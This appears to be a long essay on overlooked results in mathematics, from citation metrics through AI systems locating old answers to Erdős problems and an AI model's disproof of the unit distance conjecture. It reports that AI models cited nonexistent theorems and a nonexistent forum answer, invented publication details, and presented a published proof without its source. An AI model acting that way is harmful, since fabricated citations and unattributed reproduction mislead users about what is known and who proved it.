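Bibliometricians, who study science through citations, have tried to measure how often people overlook useful papers. In 2004 Anthony van Raan of Leiden University used the name *sleeping beauty* for a paper that is hardly cited for years and then cited often. He described each one by how long and how deeply it slept, and how many citations it received after waking. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan looked for papers that had slept for five or ten years. A paper with no citations in that time, excluding self-citations, was in a "complete coma", and one with at most one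 a year was in "deep sleep".

Such papers are rare. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used the same kind of search and found that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty, though that number depends on the cutoffs used.

Qing Ke and colleagues removed the cutoffs in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives in the t-th year after publication, and let m be the year in which it receives the most. Their *beauty coefficient* is

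B = Σ [c(0) + (c(m) − c(0))·t/m − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)),

where the sum runs over every year from t = 0 to t = m. The first two terms in the square brackets describe a straight line from the paper's first-year citations up to its peak. Each year contributes the gap between that line and the actual citations. Dividing by c(t) gives more weight to years in which few people cited the paper.

A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak has B = 0. If nobody cites a paper for ten years and it then receives 20 citations in year 10, the line rises by 2 a year. The gaps from year 0 to year 9 add up to 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the same peak came in year 20, B would be 190. B increases with both the length of the sleep and the size of the peak.

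Ke and colleagues computed B for 22 million papers from more than a century of science. They found a continuous range of values with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Many high-scoring papers became important outside the field they were published in. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes that the top 15 all scored above 2,000. A paper that nobody cites for 70 years would then need to peak at about 60 citations in a year to score that high.

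A 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on making graphite oxide has one of the highest scores. Its citations rose sharply after physicists isolated graphene in 2004, because graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for graphene. Nobody could have used the method for that purpose in 1970. The paper's ingredient age was therefore about half a century, but its exposure time was only a few years. B doesn't measure the two separately, so a high value is weak evidence that anyone missed an opportunity.

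*Delayed Recognition* comes closer to measuring missed connections because it looks at pairs of papers. It identified 1,196 pairs that later authors began to cite together only after a long delay, mostly in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology. Their beauty coefficients, calculated with a formula adapted to pairs, ranged from 34 to 1,679. The delay may still have occurred because a problem that needed both papers arose late. Citation measures also can't count papers that have yet to be recognized.

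### Matching meaning instead of words

A list of open questions makes it easier to look for overlooked answers. The largest experiments so far have used the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who scattered thousands of problems through more than a thousand papers and many letters before he died in 1996. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, mainly to track which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of them had been solved years earlier, but a visitor to the site had only just found the proof.

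Keyword search is bad at finding such proofs because it matches words, and mathematicians in different fields often describe the same thing in different words. Formulas are also hard to search for. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text which expressions mean similar things. With a search tool, it can restate a problem in another field's vocabulary, look for papers that use that vocabulary, read them, and work out whether one of their theorems implies the answer.

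Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and the mathematician Mark Sellke tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes several cases. The first was Problem 339, which people had been discussing on Bloom's website. GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first attempt, given only a screenshot of the problem's page.

The answer to Problem 515 had to be translated from another field. The problem concerns *entire functions*, which are given by power series that converge everywhere. Erdős asked in 1961 whether, for every such function f that isn't a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper contains the answer but mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. It is about integrals of e^(−F), where F is *subharmonic*, meaning that its value at the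 centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. If f is entire, then λ·log|f| is subharmonic, and substituting it for F turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ).

The theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows the value minus infinity, because log|f| drops to minus infinity wherever f is zero. GPT-5 also helped check this by pointing to the passages that made the definition clear. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

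GPT-5 had to supply a missing step for a partial answer to Problem 750, which is about graphs, or networks of points joined by edges. Erdős asked for a graph that cannot be coloured with finitely many colours if points joined by an edge must have different colours. He also wanted any m of its points to include nearly m/2 with no edges between them. A 1982 paper describes a graph in which any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two groups with no edges inside either group, where ε can be as small as one likes. The larger group then has at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which is nearly half of m. GPT-5 made this easy deduction without being asked. The paper doesn't include it, and a search engine couldn't have made it.

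Christian Pommerenke solved Problem 1043 in a 1961 paper, along with several others from the same 1958 list, but his answer was easy to miss because it was in a short remark between two theorems. Even the paper's reviewer for the standard index of mathematical literature overlooked it. Most of the work was in an earlier paper Pommerenke wrote in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the proof.

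A failed search is also informative. Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, began posting notes on the website about problems for which GPT-5 and other models could find no solution. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no answer. The note is only as reliable as the model's search, so a better model may still find one.

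All of these searches began with a question someone had already written down. But cryptographers working on SIKE had not been asking the question that leads to Kani's theorem, so a better search tool would have saved a few days at most. To find the attack earlier, a system would also have had to come up with the question.

### "Previously unsolved"

Sawhney made his first find on an idle evening in October 2025, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Sellke then found published solutions to nine more problems and partial results on eleven others. Sellke announced this on social media and described the ten solved problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

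Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, changed the claim when he repeated it, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't personally know of a paper that solves the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commented, "This is embarrassing." Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil deleted the post and that OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

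The word "found" caused part of the trouble, because it can mean either locating a proof or inventing one, and most readers thought Weil meant inventing. Even so, Bloom himself wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough". Ten questions had published answers that were unknown to the website's owner and visitors, and two people with a chatbot located them in a short time.

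### Seven hundred open problems

Sawhney and Sellke reported their successes but not how often GPT-5 failed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) counted both successes and failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They used Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. In the first days of December 2025 they ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The agent wrote an answer to each problem and checked it for errors, and people examined the answers that passed.

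| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checks passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Answers that people graded | 200 |
| – fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| – technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct answers to a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| – with an answer already public | 9 |
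| – apparently new | 4 |

For five of the nine old answers, Aletheia cited a published solution. For the other four, it wrote its own solutions, and Feng and colleagues later found essentially the same ones already in print. All nine count as retrieval in the sense that the answers already existed, although Aletheia may have worked some of them out from scratch.

We can use the dates in the paper to calculate the exposure time for each of these nine problems, meaning the number of years, up to 2025, during which both the question and its answer were public.

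| Problem | Posed | Answered | Where the answer was | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 1980 | 1977 | A theorem by Erdős and Donald Newman | 45 years |
| 1089 | 1975 | 1981 | A remark by Bannai and Bannai | 44 years |
| 992 | 1964 | 1994 | A paper by Berkes and Philipp | 31 years |
| 705 | 1981 | 2000 | A paper by O'Donnell | 25 years |
| 591 | 1982 | 2010 | A paper by Schipperus | 15 years |
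| 397 | 1980 | 2012 | A problem from a Chinese olympiad selection test | 13 years |
| 659 | 1997 | 2014 | A blog post by Sheffer, with one case missing | 11 years |
| 1105 | 1975 | 2021 | A 2005 paper for one half, an unpublished one by Yuan for the other | 4 years |
| 935 (one part) | 1976 | 2025 | A comment on the page of a related Erdős problem | 0 years |

The median is 15 years, a little longer than SIKE's 11. But these figures overstate the neglect. A specialist in infinite combinatorics could probably have answered Problem 591 at once, because it is a special case of Schipperus's main theorem. Yuan's paper was already listed on Bloom's website. In those cases, only the problem's status needed updating. Problems 333 and 1089 are better examples of forgotten answers. Three years before he posed Problem 333, Erdős had published a theorem that settles it. The two authors who answered Problem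 1089 apparently didn't know that he had asked it.

Two of the four new results settle a whole problem, and the other two each settle one part of a problem. Problem 652 is the clearest case of recombination. It concerns n points in the plane and the number of different distances from each point to the others. For some points, this number can be as small as a constant times √n. In 1997, Erdős asked whether that constant must grow without limit as k, the number of such points required, increases.

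Aletheia's proof takes k points that each have fewer than α√n different distances to the other points. It draws one circle around each of the k points for each of its distances, which gives fewer than kα√n circles. Each of the other n − k points lies on one circle around each of the k centres, so the points and circles meet at least k(n − k) times. A theorem that János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998 limits how often n points can lie on a given number of circles. Together, the two bounds show that α must be at least a constant times the fourth root of k, so the answer to Erdős's question is yes. The theorem and the question had both been public for 27 years.

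Problem 1051 took more work. It asks whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is always irrational when the whole numbers aₙ grow fast enough. Feng and colleagues considered the solution slightly non-trivial, and they and other mathematicians later extended it into a research paper with help from AI. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

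They concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". The right expert could have solved almost any of them quickly, but experts have limited time and hadn't looked. This conclusion applies only to the problems Aletheia solved, not to the other 687, many of which have resisted serious attempts. An AI system of that time was also most likely to solve easy problems, so we would expect most of the ones it solved to be neglected problems.

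The study gives a rough lower limit on how many answers people had overlooked. Aletheia found public answers to nine of the 700 problems, or 1.3 percent, even though Sawhney, Sellke and others had been searching the same list since October. The true share was probably higher, since Aletheia can't have found them all.

### Misread problems, false proofs and old results

Aletheia had already rejected 488 of its 700 answers, but more than two thirds of the answers that people graded were still wrong. Even the good answers contained errors. For Problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that doesn't seem to exist, with the wrong exponents, and the people who wrote up the proof had to replace it with Pach and Sharir's theorem. For Problem 1105, it invented publication details for Yuan's unpublished paper.

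In the 50 correct answers to unintended problems, the agent had often picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. "Convolution", for example, can mean two different operations in number theory, and nobody had told Aletheia which one Bloom's website uses. The wrong meaning often makes a hard problem trivial. In other cases the website or Erdős had left something out. Problem 75 asks for a certain kind of infinite graph, and in one 1995 paper Erdős forgot to limit how many points it may have. Aletheia solved the problem as he wrote it there, and outside experts had to explain that he had meant a harder one.

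Feng and colleagues spent the most effort checking whether the correct answers were new. At one stage they believed that nine were, but after they and outside experts searched the literature, their first public version claimed five. Then Wouter van Doorn, an amateur mathematician active on Bloom's website, noticed that the construction for Problem 935 matched one he had posted there in November 2025, in a comment on a similar problem. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had also found the remaining four before, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and had not considered them worth publishing.

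Problem 397 shows how elementary a supposedly open problem can be. The central binomial coefficient C(m) is the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of different central binomial coefficients equal. There are infinitely many, and one of them is

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

Aletheia found a formula that gives one such equation for every whole number from 3 upwards. Users of GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system, Aristotle, later found the same formula independently. It then turned out that essentially the same question had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that someone on an internet forum had called it too easy.

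Problem 333 led to a more public mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. Barreto believed a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself for the first time. Within hours another user pointed to the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and said this was the second time it had happened to him.

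An AI system can also reproduce a published proof without any sign that it is doing so. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* includes a case reported by the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. The problem involves n points and all the edges between them. The goal is to find the fewest lists of edges such that, for every group of two or more points, at least one list contains an odd number of the edges inside the group. For three points, a single list of all three edges is enough, because it contains one edge for each pair and three for the whole group.

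A simple argument with random lists shows that about n lists are enough. GPT-5 first argued that fewer would never be enough, citing a nonexistent internet forum answer. When Guruswami and Gopalan objected, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 lists (rounded down) are necessary. The two then found a construction that needs only that many, which settled a question they had been curious about for years.

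But Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same result, with an identical proof, nearly three years earlier. In their first conversation, Guruswami and Gopalan had asked GPT-5 for a solution, and it gave them one without a source. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it identified Alon's paper. So it helps to ask separately whether a result is already known, ideally in a new conversation.

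Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not opened the published solutions to the four problems it appeared to rediscover. But the logs can't show what the model absorbed in training. For Problem 1089, the agent never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel. Feng and colleagues think it very likely reproduced the earlier work from its training.

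To estimate what a model could do next, it is very important to know whether it recalled a proof or worked it out, though this makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true or a cipher is safe. A model that repeats proofs from its training data can collect existing answers, but repeating them is no evidence that it can combine results nobody has combined before.

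Software that checks proofs can catch false ones, but not the other two failures. Lean, the most widely used program of this kind, confirms that a proof establishes a statement written in its formal language. It can't confirm that the statement is the one Erdős had in mind, or that nobody has proved it before. People still have to check both, and they are short of time. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that users now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system has written and checked, and that no human will ever read.

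### Tao's list

Tao's public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems separates solutions that an AI system produced from published solutions that one helped to find. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that about 100 problems had been marked solved since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. At about the same time, Feng and colleagues counted only eight problems that AI systems had fully solved in an apparently new way without human help, plus two that they had partly solved.

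The first new solution that Tao accepted as more or less autonomous was to Problem 728, in January 2026. Barreto and Price obtained it from GPT-5.2 Pro. Nobody could find the result in the literature, though similar results with similar proofs existed. Tao noted that in most earlier cases, somebody had later found a published solution.

Success was also rare at that point. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, including failed ones. The database showed a success rate of one to two percent, mostly on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Aletheia's rate of 13 out of 700, or 1.9 percent, is similar. The database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, has separate labels for attempts that contain a mistake, solve the wrong problem on a technicality, or follow immediately from known results.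 Feng and colleagues ran into much the same failures.

New solutions became much more common in 2026. In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, whose answer was not in the literature. Tao has since turned from the Erdős problems to other work, and Alon has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI systems can.

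The latest totals, from Bloom's database, include solutions by both people and AI. In early February 2026 the database contained 1,179 problems, of which 483 were solved. By September it had 1,221, of which 576 were resolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*. Lean-checked solutions existed for 318. Some of the increase comes from problems Bloom added during the year, and a change of status can still mean that somebody found the answer in an old paper.

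To measure progress on harder problems, the research group Epoch AI had Bloom choose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom roughly estimated that AI systems had by then solved three to five problems of this standard. Overlooked papers are unlikely to settle many of the 68, because mathematicians and AI systems had been searching the literature for answers to Erdős's problems for almost a year before Bloom chose them.

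## Combining old results from distant fields: the unit distance problem

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem. Most of the ideas the disproof needed had been in print for years, in a branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem knew well. The model had to put them together, because no old paper contained the answer for a literature search to find.

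### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid can give more. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so in a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1, so a large grid has about 8n pairs. Using 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead of 65 = 5 × 13 gives each point far from the edge 32 others at distance 1, for a total of about 16n pairs.

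Each additional prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger, and the grid has to be wide enough to contain the distance, so the number of points grows much faster than the number of neighbours. The best choice gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent falls towards 1, but very slowly.

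Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: n points have at most n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. To refute this, it is enough to find arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, for one fixed δ above zero, however small. The best known upper bound is much higher, a constant times n^(4/3), which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

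On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had found such sets. Lijie Chen gave the model the problem, and Sellke and Sawhney, who had earlier used GPT-5 to find old answers to Erdős's questions, checked its proof. Nine mathematicians then wrote a simpler version of the proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The explanation below follows that version.

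### From the Gaussian integers to larger fields

We can treat the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. The points of a grid with spacing 1 are then the *Gaussian integers*, and two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. Some primes, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), factor further among the Gaussian integers. The two factors are mirror images with the same absolute value, so their quotient, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, has absolute value 1. With k such primes, we can multiply the quotients together, choosing for each prime which factor goes on top. This gives 2^k numbers of absolute value 1, whose denominators all divide the product of the primes. In a grid fine enough to contain these numbers, adding any of them to a grid point gives another grid point exactly one unit away.

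The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger *number fields*. A number field consists of all the numbers we can make from the rational numbers and a few extra ones, such as i or √2, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its *degree* is how many rational numbers it takes to specify one element. The degree is 2 for the numbers a + bi, and 4 if we also include √2.

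The integers of these larger fields don't form a grid in the plane. Numbers of the form a + b√2, for example, crowd together on the line, since √2 − 1 is about 0.41 and its powers come as close to zero as we like. We can separate them by recording a second value for each number, with −√2 in place of √2. The second value of √2 − 1 is about −2.41, and its powers grow in size as the powers of 0.41 shrink. Plotted as pairs of values, the numbers form a lattice.

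The proof uses fields of degree 2f, made by adding i to a field L of degree f whose numbers have only real values in this sense. Each integer of the larger field has f complex values (and their mirror images), which make it a point in a 2f-dimensional lattice. These fields, called CM fields, are convenient because if one value of a number has absolute value 1, all its values do.

### Split primes and the pigeonhole step

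A prime *splits completely* in a field if it breaks into as many different factors as the field's degree allows. In the Gaussian integers, for example, 101 splits into (10 + i)(10 − i). In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f mirror-image pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. If we choose k factors from each pair, allowing repeats, the first member of each pair can appear anywhere from 0 to k times, which gives (k + 1)^f combinations.

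These factors are usually *ideals* rather than numbers. An ideal is a set that behaves like the multiples of a single number, even when no such number exists. Mathematicians use ideals to restore unique factorisation, because in most number fields an integer can factor into primes in more than one way. Ideals fall into h classes, where h is the field's *class number*, and the quotient of two ideals from the same class comes from a single number.

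There are (k + 1)^f ideals and only h classes, so by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least (k + 1)^f/h of them. Dividing each ideal in that class by one fixed member of the class gives that many different numbers α. Dividing each α by its mirror image then gives a number of absolute value 1 whose denominator divides 101^(2k).

### Class field towers

The class number could cancel the gain. It is at most the size of the field's *discriminant*, a whole number whose square root is proportional to the volume of the lattice's basic cell. In many families of fields, the discriminant grows so fast with the degree that no fixed k would be large enough. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields whose discriminants stay below a constant raised to the power f.

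Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that such sequences exist. They built *class field towers*, in which each field contains the one before and no new prime divides the discriminant. In the simplified proof, only 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 can divide the discriminant. Their product is r = 510,510, and the discriminant is at most r^(2f).

The last step is to show that the tower never stops. Its symmetries form a group, which mathematicians describe by generators and relations between them. A theorem that goes back to Golod and Shafarevich shows that a group of this type is infinite if it has d generators and at most d²/4 relations. This tower's group has five generators, so the limit is 25/4 = 6.25 relations. It has at most five relations, and requiring 101 to split completely adds one more, which makes at most six, so the group is infinite and the tower never stops.

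### Down to the plane

Dividing the field's integers by 101^(2k) gives a lattice that includes the numbers of absolute value 1. The construction takes every point of this lattice (shifted, if necessary) whose f values all have absolute value at most R, and keeps only each point's first value. This projects the points from 2f dimensions onto the plane, and no two land in the same place. Adding one of the numbers of absolute value 1 to a point moves each of its f values by one unit. Unless the point was near the edge, the result is also one of the chosen points, and the two are one unit apart in the plane.

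There are at most C^f chosen points for some constant C. If k is large enough, each point has on average at least c^f neighbours, where c is a constant above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that C = 1,024 and c = 2. For f = 10, there are n = 2^100 points with 2^10 = n^(1/10) neighbours each. For f = 20, there are n = 2^200 points with 2^20 neighbours each, which is again n^(1/10). The exponent stays fixed as n grows, which Erdős had conjectured was impossible. If we kept the same field and only made R larger, the number of neighbours would grow more slowly than any fixed power of n.

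The actual constants are much less favourable. The simplified proof uses a k of about 7.6 × 10^17 and gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. Alon and colleagues were not trying to make the exponent large, and doubling k in their formula would raise it to about 1 + 2.5 × 10^−20.

The model's own proof gave no explicit exponent and was a little more complicated than the simplified version. It used many split primes, taking one factor from each pair, while the simplified version uses many factors of a single prime. The model's approach works because a tower whose discriminant involves ℓ primes can have roughly ℓ² split primes. Each split prime gives 2^f combinations, for a total of about 2^(ℓ²f), which outgrows the discriminant when ℓ is large. After reading the proof, Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that one split prime is enough.

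Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, then tightened every step and reached an exponent of 1.014114. He replaced the class number with a smaller quantity, the class number of the whole field divided by that of L. He also let primes split only partly, which makes it much easier to keep the tower infinite. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reports that by late May someone had claimed an exponent of about 1.034.

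These results concern what eventually happens as n grows. By a rough estimate, Sawin's bound overtakes Erdős's grid only when n has more than 10^20 digits. For any set of points small enough to store in a computer, the 1946 grid still gives the better bound.

### What was already in print

| Part of the proof | In print since | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unit distances in a grid of Gaussian integers | 1946 | Erdős's own lower bound |
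| Infinite class field towers | 1964 | Golod and Shafarevich, in number theory |
| Lattices built from these towers | 1980s | Error-correcting codes and sphere packings |
| Pigeonhole step with small split primes | 2007 | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, to bound parts of class groups |
| Towers in which infinitely many primes split completely | 2021 | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, in number theory |
| Counting numbers of absolute value 1 while the degree grows | 2026 | New |
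| Using those numbers to make unit distances in the plane | 2026 | New |

Hendrik Lenstra, whose integer programming algorithm Shamir had used against the knapsack cipher, was among those who had used such towers to build codes. Codes and sphere packings are naturally high-dimensional, so a lattice in many dimensions is a more obvious thing to try for them than for a problem about points in the plane.

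The question is older than every ingredient except the grid, so ingredient age and exposure time are the same here. Both are five years if the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna counts as necessary. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, thinks the model probably used that work, based on its recorded reasoning. But the version with a single split prime follows from much older results about towers, so the last ingredient it needs is the pigeonhole argument of 2007, which gives 19 years. A specialist who considered the pigeonhole step routine would count from 1964 and get 62 years. Nineteen years seems fairest, and it is longer than the exposure time of any cipher discussed earlier, however one dates those.

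The proof counts as recombination under the specialist test, though it is close to the border. Its two new steps are short, and the whole simplified argument can be written in a few pages for a reader who has taken one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory. Even so, Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, wrote that he would have recommended the proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals.

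### Why nobody had found it

Bloom, in his comments in Alon and colleagues, listed four things that had to be true of the same good mathematician. That person had to

1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying he believed it;
3. expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length;
4. know class field theory well enough to see that existing results supply the towers.

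A mathematician is very unlikely to meet all four of these conditions, though none is very unlikely on its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are 1 in 20, 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 40,000, so there would be only about a 1 in 10 chance that anyone in a group of 4,000 capable mathematicians met them all. The conditions aren't really independent, because an algebraic number theorist is more likely to meet the third and fourth but less likely to be working on a problem in discrete geometry at all.

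For an AI system, the first condition is met when someone types in the problem, and training on the literature largely meets the fourth. With the same invented numbers, each attempt would then have a 1 in 100 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds would be about 63 percent. The true chance may have been higher. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reported that most of it went into looking for a counterexample, so the second condition was a much smaller obstacle for the model than for people.

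Mathematicians had reasons to believe the conjecture besides Erdős's authority. It would imply nearly the best possible answer to another of his questions, how many different distances n points must determine. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved that answer by other means. Gowers wrote that this made him expect a proof of the unit distance conjecture too, and that trying to disprove it never occurred to him. Others had shown that the conjecture holds for "most" non-Euclidean ways of measuring distance in the plane.

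In his comments, Sawin described a calculation that would have discouraged anyone who tried other number fields. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and let the radius grow. The number of neighbours then depends on how many prime ideals below a given size split, and to leading order that number is the same for every field, so each field gives Erdős's bound again. The smaller terms differ between fields, but they fluctuate, so different fields do better at different sizes. Nothing in the calculation suggests that it would help to fix the radius and use a sequence of fields of growing degree, which is the approach that succeeded.

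Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in number fields, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, but did not find one. He considered families of fields whose degree stays bounded. He also thought of increasing the degree, but found this "very scary" because it often fails and requires choosing how large the primes and the ball should be, and how much splitting to demand, with little intuition as a guide. He suggested that AI systems may be able to explore such situations for longer without being overwhelmed.

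Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer, suspected that a well-known problem can have a short solution when the people working on it share a mistaken belief, or when the solution uses ideas from a field they don't know. If so, he wrote, mathematicians have missed some good results because of the pressure to specialise. He also thought that few famous problems are like this, since most seem to need new theory. AI systems have had their best autonomous results by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This approach covers many questions that no specialist had chosen to study.

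Melanie Matchett Wood went further. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her view fits the idea of a latent insight very well, but it can't be tested, and the people best placed to judge it had all seen the answer. Tsimerman's failed attempt is some evidence against her view, though he was one person working briefly and she had a team in mind.

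Both Wood and Aaronson warned against drawing conclusions from a success alone. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and failures get far less publicity. This recombination shows that the overhang contained at least one important result, but the success rate over the whole collection would be better evidence of how many others an AI system could find.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

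Gowers and his research group in Cambridge have been looking for a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Their informal idea, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", is to ask how much help experts would need. If the shortest sufficient list of hints takes k bits to write down, and experts then need time t to complete the proof, its difficulty is roughly

2^k + t.

The first term is 2^k because an expert with no hints could try every possible list of k bits.

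For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggested that the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. A general-purpose book of hints could use a single bit to say whether to look for a counterexample or a proof, but he thought this hint should count as more than one bit because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The second hint is to generalise Erdős's construction, which leads fairly naturally from the Gaussian integers to other number fields. Sawin proposed a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree while using prime ideals of bounded size. He thought it would help a lot but would probably not reduce the rest to an exercise.

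By the standard rule, a hint is worth log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability an expert gives to the idea. At the earlier figure of 1 in 10 each, the first two hints are worth about 3.3 bits apiece, or 6.6 together, which corresponds to a factor of 2^6.6, or about 100. Multiplying Bloom's second and third conditions gave the same factor. His first and fourth conditions don't appear because the measure applies to an expert who has the right knowledge and is already working on the problem. If an expert gave the idea in Sawin's hint a probability of 1 in 100, the hint would add 6.6 bits and raise the factor to 10,000.

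Gowers guessed that the list of hints for this problem is fairly short, since "look it up" is enough of a hint for anything already in the literature. He thought Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances would need a much longer list, because it depends on several surprising ideas with no obvious link to the problem. That helps explain why he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, not proved it as he had first thought. A proof would have taken a major new idea.

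By this measure, recombination and new theory differ in degree. Retrieval needs almost no hints, recombination needs a few, and new theory needs many. The measure also explains why an AI system with broad knowledge and plenty of time could do well on problems with short lists of hints but still fail on those with long ones, since each extra bit doubles the search. Gowers called this speculation, and nobody has compiled the book of hints. A rough test would be to give experts who haven't seen a proof one hint at a time and record how many they need to finish it.

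### Recombination or new theory?

In August 2026, security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI's advances in mathematics were either counterexamples or applications of existing techniques that experts had not known about or thought to use. None had required extensive new theory, they wrote, and they concluded that AI systems were still weak at building it, though that might change soon.

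The unit distance result fits both of the essay's categories. Bloom, too, noted that it introduces none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Shankar, however, thought the model had shown "original ingenious ideas". Both can be right, because it can take ingenuity to see that two old results belong together.

Commenters on Aaronson's blog had made a similar argument in May, saying that Erdős's problems were never serious mathematics and that theory-heavy fields such as algebraic geometry remained untouched. He replied that they should look at the trend over four years, and that major problems in those fields would be solved too. By November there was much better evidence for judging both claims.

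Some of that evidence supports the essay. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with internal friction, can break down in finite time. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This was very difficult work, but Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work.

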